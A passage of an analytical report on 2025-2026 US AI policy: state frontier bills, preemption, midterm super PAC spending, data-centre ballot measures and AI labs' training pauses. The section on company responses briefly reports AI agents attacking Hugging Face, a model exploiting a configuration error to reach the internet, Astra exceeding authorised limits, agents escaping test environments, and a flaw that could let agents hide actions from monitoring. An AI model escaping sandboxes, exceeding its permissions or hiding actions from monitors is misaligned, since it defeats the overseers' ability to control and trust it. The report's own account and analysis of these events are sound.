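
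### California, New York and Illinois

California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, which makes their contact with legislators easy to prove. In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led advocacy group Encode, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

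California's bill SB 1047 went fairly far in addressing the fear of unforeseen failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise the alarm about catastrophic risks. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too. The experts had also recommended disclosure, but Newsom convened them after vetoing a bill that the sponsors had promoted, so their advice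 does not explain the law better than the campaign does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the last weeks before it became law.

To achieve this success, the sponsors gave up the strongest parts of the earlier bill. SB 53 requires neither outside audits nor a means of shutdown. Its reporting duty is also narrow, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under that category. Officials also receive incident reports after the failure, so the reports are useful only when people can recover from it.

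New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition came closer to what PauseAI wants than anything in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before signing the bill in December, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. Safety groups had campaigned for the bill, but much of what remained can be attributed to the California law.

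Illinois SB 315 is part of the same wave of state legislation. Unless there is evidence that a particular group's demand reached the bill's drafters, the simplest explanation is that Illinois, the third state, copied from the first two without hearing from any campaigner.

None of the groups that sponsored SB 53 made their support conditional on a pause. The strong grade therefore applies to lobbyists who asked for disclosure, and it is little evidence of how much influence protest marchers have.

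### The fight over preemption

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The halt would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which neither governor had signed yet. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

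AI safety groups had lobbied against the halt, but they had much larger allies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Children's charities wanted to keep state rules on online safety, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a shorter halt and then withdrew her support the day before the vote. By then the halt was certain to fail, and even Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. The 99 votes to remove it therefore overstate how many senators opposed preemption, and most of the objections were not about unforeseen failures.

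The industry argues for a single national law on the grounds that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued in December 2026 that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. CCIA also estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this depends on the group's assumptions about how fast AI would spread.

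Within months, Republicans tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan reported in November 2025 in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists his administration's steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. None of these steps is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can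 cancel a state's law.

Pressure can work even where legal power is doubtful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and protected whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate. The White House meets the first three conditions, and no better explanation is obvious, so its influence in Utah deserves the same grade as the campaigners' in California. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

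Congress meanwhile moved towards a compromise. In June, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. SB 53 mostly covers disclosure and incident reporting.

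On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that would instead make federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Protesters outside Anthropic demanded a ban on such work the same day, too late to have caused the change. The election is a much better explanation for the retreat on preemption.

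### Money in the midterms

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Public First wants stricter rules and relies heavily on money from Anthropic and its staff. Guardrails Alliance, founded in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates, takes money from technology workers and teachers' unions.

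Published totals for their spending differ by tens of millions of dollars:

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | Federal filings by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First's own figure ($63 million) plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future | $117 million |

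The second figure comes from a tracker that Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The first two totals cover spending for or against candidates for Congress. The third is broader because both sides also spent in state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. For example, NDTV Profit mentions more than $2 million for the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida. The federal records that Gage used also lacked some late spending. They showed $3.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, while press reports gave $4.8 million. Such items explain only a few million dollars of the gap. The rest probably went to other state races, issue advertising and running costs.

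The groups spent roughly $70 million to $80 million on congressional races, and more in total. The side that wants regulation spent more than the other side, by both Gage's count and the groups' totals. Gage counted $44.4 million for the side that wants regulation and $27.9 million for the other.

The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. Leading the Future could claim to have punished Bores for writing the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future also lost donations over the fight. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's employees, and that the group's only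 named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

After that, the two networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Success rates are therefore a poor guide to influence. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats and would have won without help.

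Anthropic's role makes it harder to claim that a popular movement beat the industry. The company gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. Sledge notes that it barred the use of its gift on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for them. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies from newcomers, and Anthropic is now one of the largest of those companies, though its money does not make the rules bad. The money did put its chief executive on the same side in a New York primary as protesters who later fasted outside its offices in November.

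### Did AI decide any races?

Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat in San Francisco. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. His district is one of the most Democratic in the country, so his win shows little more than that writing AI laws did not end his career.

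Manny Rutinel took a competitive seat in Colorado from the Republicans after making his record on AI central to his campaign. The Colorado law he helped to write in 2024 mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. His victory is therefore poor evidence that voters fear AI systems that fail without warning.

The candidates' parties explain the results better than which AI group backed them. Gage names nine notable candidates backed by Public First and four backed by Leading the Future. Guessing that every Democrat won and every Republican lost would be right for 12 of the 13, while guessing that Public First's candidates won and Leading the Future's lost would be right for only eight. The sample is small and hand-picked, and two of the candidates ran against each other, but the difference is large.

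The sitting president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters also had complaints about Trump's government unrelated to AI. In the exit poll, far more voters called the cost of living, which includes fuel prices, important than AI and data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes national political conditions that carried Democrats to victory even in Texas and South Carolina. Graham lost in South Carolina to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", but other Republicans also lost.

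Guardrails Alliance has the most impressive record, since all five candidates it opposed in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The fifth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, is a Democrat, so the swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat. The group spent more than $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, and another $300,000 for the progressive who beat him. His defeat is the best single piece of evidence that AI money changed a race, but he had nearly lost to a fellow Democrat in 2022, before these groups existed.

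Politicians may act on what they believe about an election even if they are wrong. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

### The votes on data centres

Local votes on data centres had a clearer result. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large projects.

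The lower figure of 33 out of 45 is an early count from another tracking site. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that by early Wednesday 33 restrictions had passed, six more were on course to pass, one had failed and five places had yet to report results. The two trackers disagree about how many measures there were, probably because they define a data-centre measure differently. Chen, in *Election results 2026*, gives a third figure, 46 out of 47, which adds six votes from earlier in the year to Bonatesta's count. Three more votes were due in December.

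The measures were milder than some headlines suggested. Five were full bans, twelve were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. About half of the 40 results therefore stopped any construction, and nine of the measures were not binding. Many of the limits apply only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. By the earlier estimate, a month-long training run of 10^25 operations needs only about 14 megawatts, so a town with such a cap could still host training for a model large enough to be covered by the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The same article notes that sites that already have permission may become more valuable, which would reward the companies that built first.

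The evidence that groups seeking a pause influenced these measures is weak. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and an organiser in Florida said that people at the door almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Canvassers report in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that they heard about bills, jobs and surveillance. The evidence for local campaigners' influence is much stronger. They asked for limits, put them on the ballot themselves and won, even though companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, by one activist group's estimate.

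### What Democrats plan for January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. They plan bills to protect households from the cost of powering data centres, require independent tests of advanced systems and settle when companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, named energy costs as a priority. The data-centre campaigns demand action on those costs, which a company could take without testing its models.

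Other plans address the fear of unforeseen failure more directly. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Leading House Democrats have asked five companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

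In September, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). A few days later, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. Jeffries has since declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. Investigations will be easier than legislation because the majority can summon witnesses without the president's consent. Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

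Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and prefers voluntary promises, such as the accord companies signed at the White House in September. Three days after the election he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence budget, so that Trump could not reject the rules without rejecting the whole bill.

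## How have AI companies responded?

AI companies can give campaigners much of what they want without waiting for Congress. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines how institutions usually react to such demands by comparing 43 disputes in which people challenged those who build, use or regulate AI. They include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and Guido Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic.

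### Forty-three disputes over AI

The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "strike" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from two academic studies and the press. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. A dispute qualified only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable institution. The researchers stopped adding disputes when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of behaviour. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because they had found sources the first coder had missed.

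Institutions responded in six ways:

- *Denying responsibility.* Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
- *Denying or downplaying harm.* The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report that a car had dragged a pedestrian.
- *Restricting challenges.* Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York.
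- *Defending the system.* Boris Johnson called the algorithm that graded British A-levels in 2020 "robust" and "dependable".
- *Avoiding scrutiny.* The state of Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- *Conceding a little, or late.* Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on monitoring them.

The most successful disputes brought compensation for individuals, the repair or withdrawal of a system, or a change in law or policy, while others brought little or nothing. Pi and colleagues attribute the differences to five factors: whether people could trace a real harm to someone, how broad and visible the coalition was, what the institution stood to lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a change, and how the challengers framed the problem. The A-level students won within days because the harm was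 obvious, one decision had caused it, and teachers' grades were a ready alternative.

The researchers recorded a "symbolic or no" response for only two disputes, the pause letter and the hunger strike. Both also had a "symbolic or no" outcome. The letter had famous signatories, but the harm it warned about was in the future and its demand threatened the whole industry's plans. In the hunger strike, Reichstadter fasted for 30 days with no reported dialogue with Anthropic.

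Pi and colleagues chose well-publicised disputes for their variety, so the collection cannot show how often campaigns succeed. They also drew the five factors from the same cases the factors are supposed to explain. The summer of 2026 offers a partial check, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a predicted harm became a real one with a known victim and culprit. If the study is right, companies should have made concessions more readily afterwards, at least where these were not too burdensome.

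### Pauses, pledges and essays

AI companies did make concessions, although the first promise came before the attack. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. In July, employees of the leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed it with 1,385 others and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at such companies. She said it asked the US government to pace AI development, but Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a milder request to prepare in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

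On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

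OpenAI also changed how it handles alarms such as the one in June. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it covers. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

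Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) sets out his reasons. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face would be far more dangerous. He still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

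Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls,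 an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause in September, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to escape from its own test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The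 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Amodei announced another delay on 30 November, in a second essay. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He added that no incident had prompted the decision (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

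| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Public products | 11 days |
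| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller research, product releases | At least six weeks |

The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023. OpenAI's two halts lasted about 25 days in total, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Still, a six-week delay is a real disadvantage if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

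Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company released new models on schedule ten days before it sold shares to the public. But the blog also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably genuine.

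Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other staff are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

### Subpoenas, dismissals and a dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its safety policy's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The June pledge did not fully replace the old promise, because the old promise applied regardless of what others did. The November delay went further than either commitment required.

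OpenAI has used the courts against its critics. In 2025 it was defending a lawsuit in which Musk tried to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. That October, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a sponsor of California's AI bill SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for material including his private messages about the bill. He saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics.

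OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so the company wanted to know who was paying for it. Encode said Musk was not paying. A litigant may reasonably ask about a rival's funding, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to do that. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it did not look good. In the study's terms, this restricts a challenge, because a small group has to pay lawyers even if it has nothing to hide.

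OpenAI has also fallen out with employees who wanted more outside scrutiny. By 9 October 2026 it had dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who responded with a public letter, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both accounts. OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, and says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. They had warned inside the company that new designs might make AI systems harder to understand and control.

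OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The promise of outside evaluators has the same problem. Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October but excluded the design of its models because it considered the risk of leaks too high. OpenAI redacted some of what METR wanted to publish from its review. Companies have legitimate secrets, some of which thieves could misuse. But if a new design makes a model harder to monitor, an evaluator who is not allowed to see or discuss the design cannot properly judge the risk.

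Even the companies that want to slow down argue against stopping. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that they couldn't. His argument depends on safety research succeeding within a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, though his argument depends on China being willing.

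Also on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit. They would cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as safeguards improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the article on the slowdown, reports that they would measure intelligence by how well a model predicts text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits laboratories calculate this differently. A greater weakness is that this measure does not reveal particular abilities, so a model could stay under the cap and still be unexpectedly good at hacking. Altman and Brockman also did not specify what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap.

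### What caused the concessions?

The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause of OpenAI's halts. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use internet-connected tools in its research systems. It also stopped training in September, on the same day a model escaped. It named the incident as a reason in both cases. The year's earlier marches had taken place months before, in February and March, and Reichstadter's hunger strike the previous autumn had produced no result.

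This fits the study's explanation fairly well. The demand to stop had hardly changed since 2023, but there was now a victim, and OpenAI could reduce the immediate danger by stopping for a few weeks instead of giving up its business. Other things changed too, so this does not prove the explanation.

If Amodei is right that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, there must be another explanation. The prospectus shows that the company had decided on the delay by 26 October, before the midterm results, the demonstrations of 19 November and the hunger strike that began that month, so none of these can have caused it. The remaining possible explanations are the company's own judgement, its employees and the prospect of regulation.

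The evidence that employees influenced AI companies is stronger than the evidence that protesters did. Amodei's first essay came two months after the petition and used a phrase from it as the title. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning only days earlier. Skilled staff are also expensive to replace. Pi and colleagues cite a precedent from 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But a contract with Israel survived similar protests because it barred Google from withdrawing. Amodei also had his own reasons for writing the essay, so the employees' influence rates as "partial" by the standard applied to laws.

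Regulation was approaching at the same time. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry standards body in July, before anyone knew of the Hugging Face attack. Sanders and Casar announced their bill nine days before Amodei's first essay. A company that expects rules has reason to show restraint and to propose rules it can accept. No company has given this as its motive, though a company would be unlikely to admit it.

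The June pledge is the best evidence that the protests had an effect, because it came three months after protesters at Michaël Trazzi's march asked Anthropic to commit publicly to a pause. But the pledge takes effect only when every competitor joins, so it commits the company to very little, and the company might have made it without the march.

Campaigners may also have had an indirect effect by shaping what employees and politicians believed before the incidents happened. Finding out whether they did would require testimony from the people who signed the petition or made the decisions, not just a comparison of dates. In his remarks about the 2023 letter, Amodei does not credit the people who wrote it.

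### Do rules protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to bring about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading companies shape rules to suit themselves. For example, if a law required an audit that costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent.

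Critics gained some evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. According to UA.News, one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to amend the draft, including the part on federal rules overriding state laws. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but leaves a regulator to define that group. If the regulator sets a low threshold, start-ups and developers of freely available models will also have to comply.

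Slowing down may also benefit the leaders financially. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors would see a clearer path to profit if the race eased. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked in its headline whether the September calls amounted to a "strategic retreat". Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei published his second essay, but the company also joined a large share index that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce demand for the chips his company sells.

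Other evidence counts against regulatory capture. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, it would hurt the leading company most, because a rival two months behind could catch up before a 90-day wait ended. Amodei also now says federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, which is worse for a company that wants one lenient law. If regulation plainly protected large companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, but they fought it, and Brockman has paid for election campaigns against strict rules.

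The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas AI regulation has become a prominent public issue, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes more prominent. This is more reassuring about a law's broad outline than about details such as thresholds and exemptions, which few voters follow.

Companies also have a legal reason to ask for rules. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law would remove that risk and also keep careful companies from losing to faster ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI considered its September pause costly and wants common standards for the second reason.

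The text of a bill is better evidence of whether it serves safety than the motives of its supporters, because a company can propose a good rule out of self-interest or sincerely propose one that happens to shut out its competitors. A law written for safety would place the strictest requirements on the most capable developers, let independent people check them, and exempt small companies unless their models were equally dangerous. Amodei's five principles mostly meet these criteria on paper, but they don't yet specify the threshold that would decide who has to comply.
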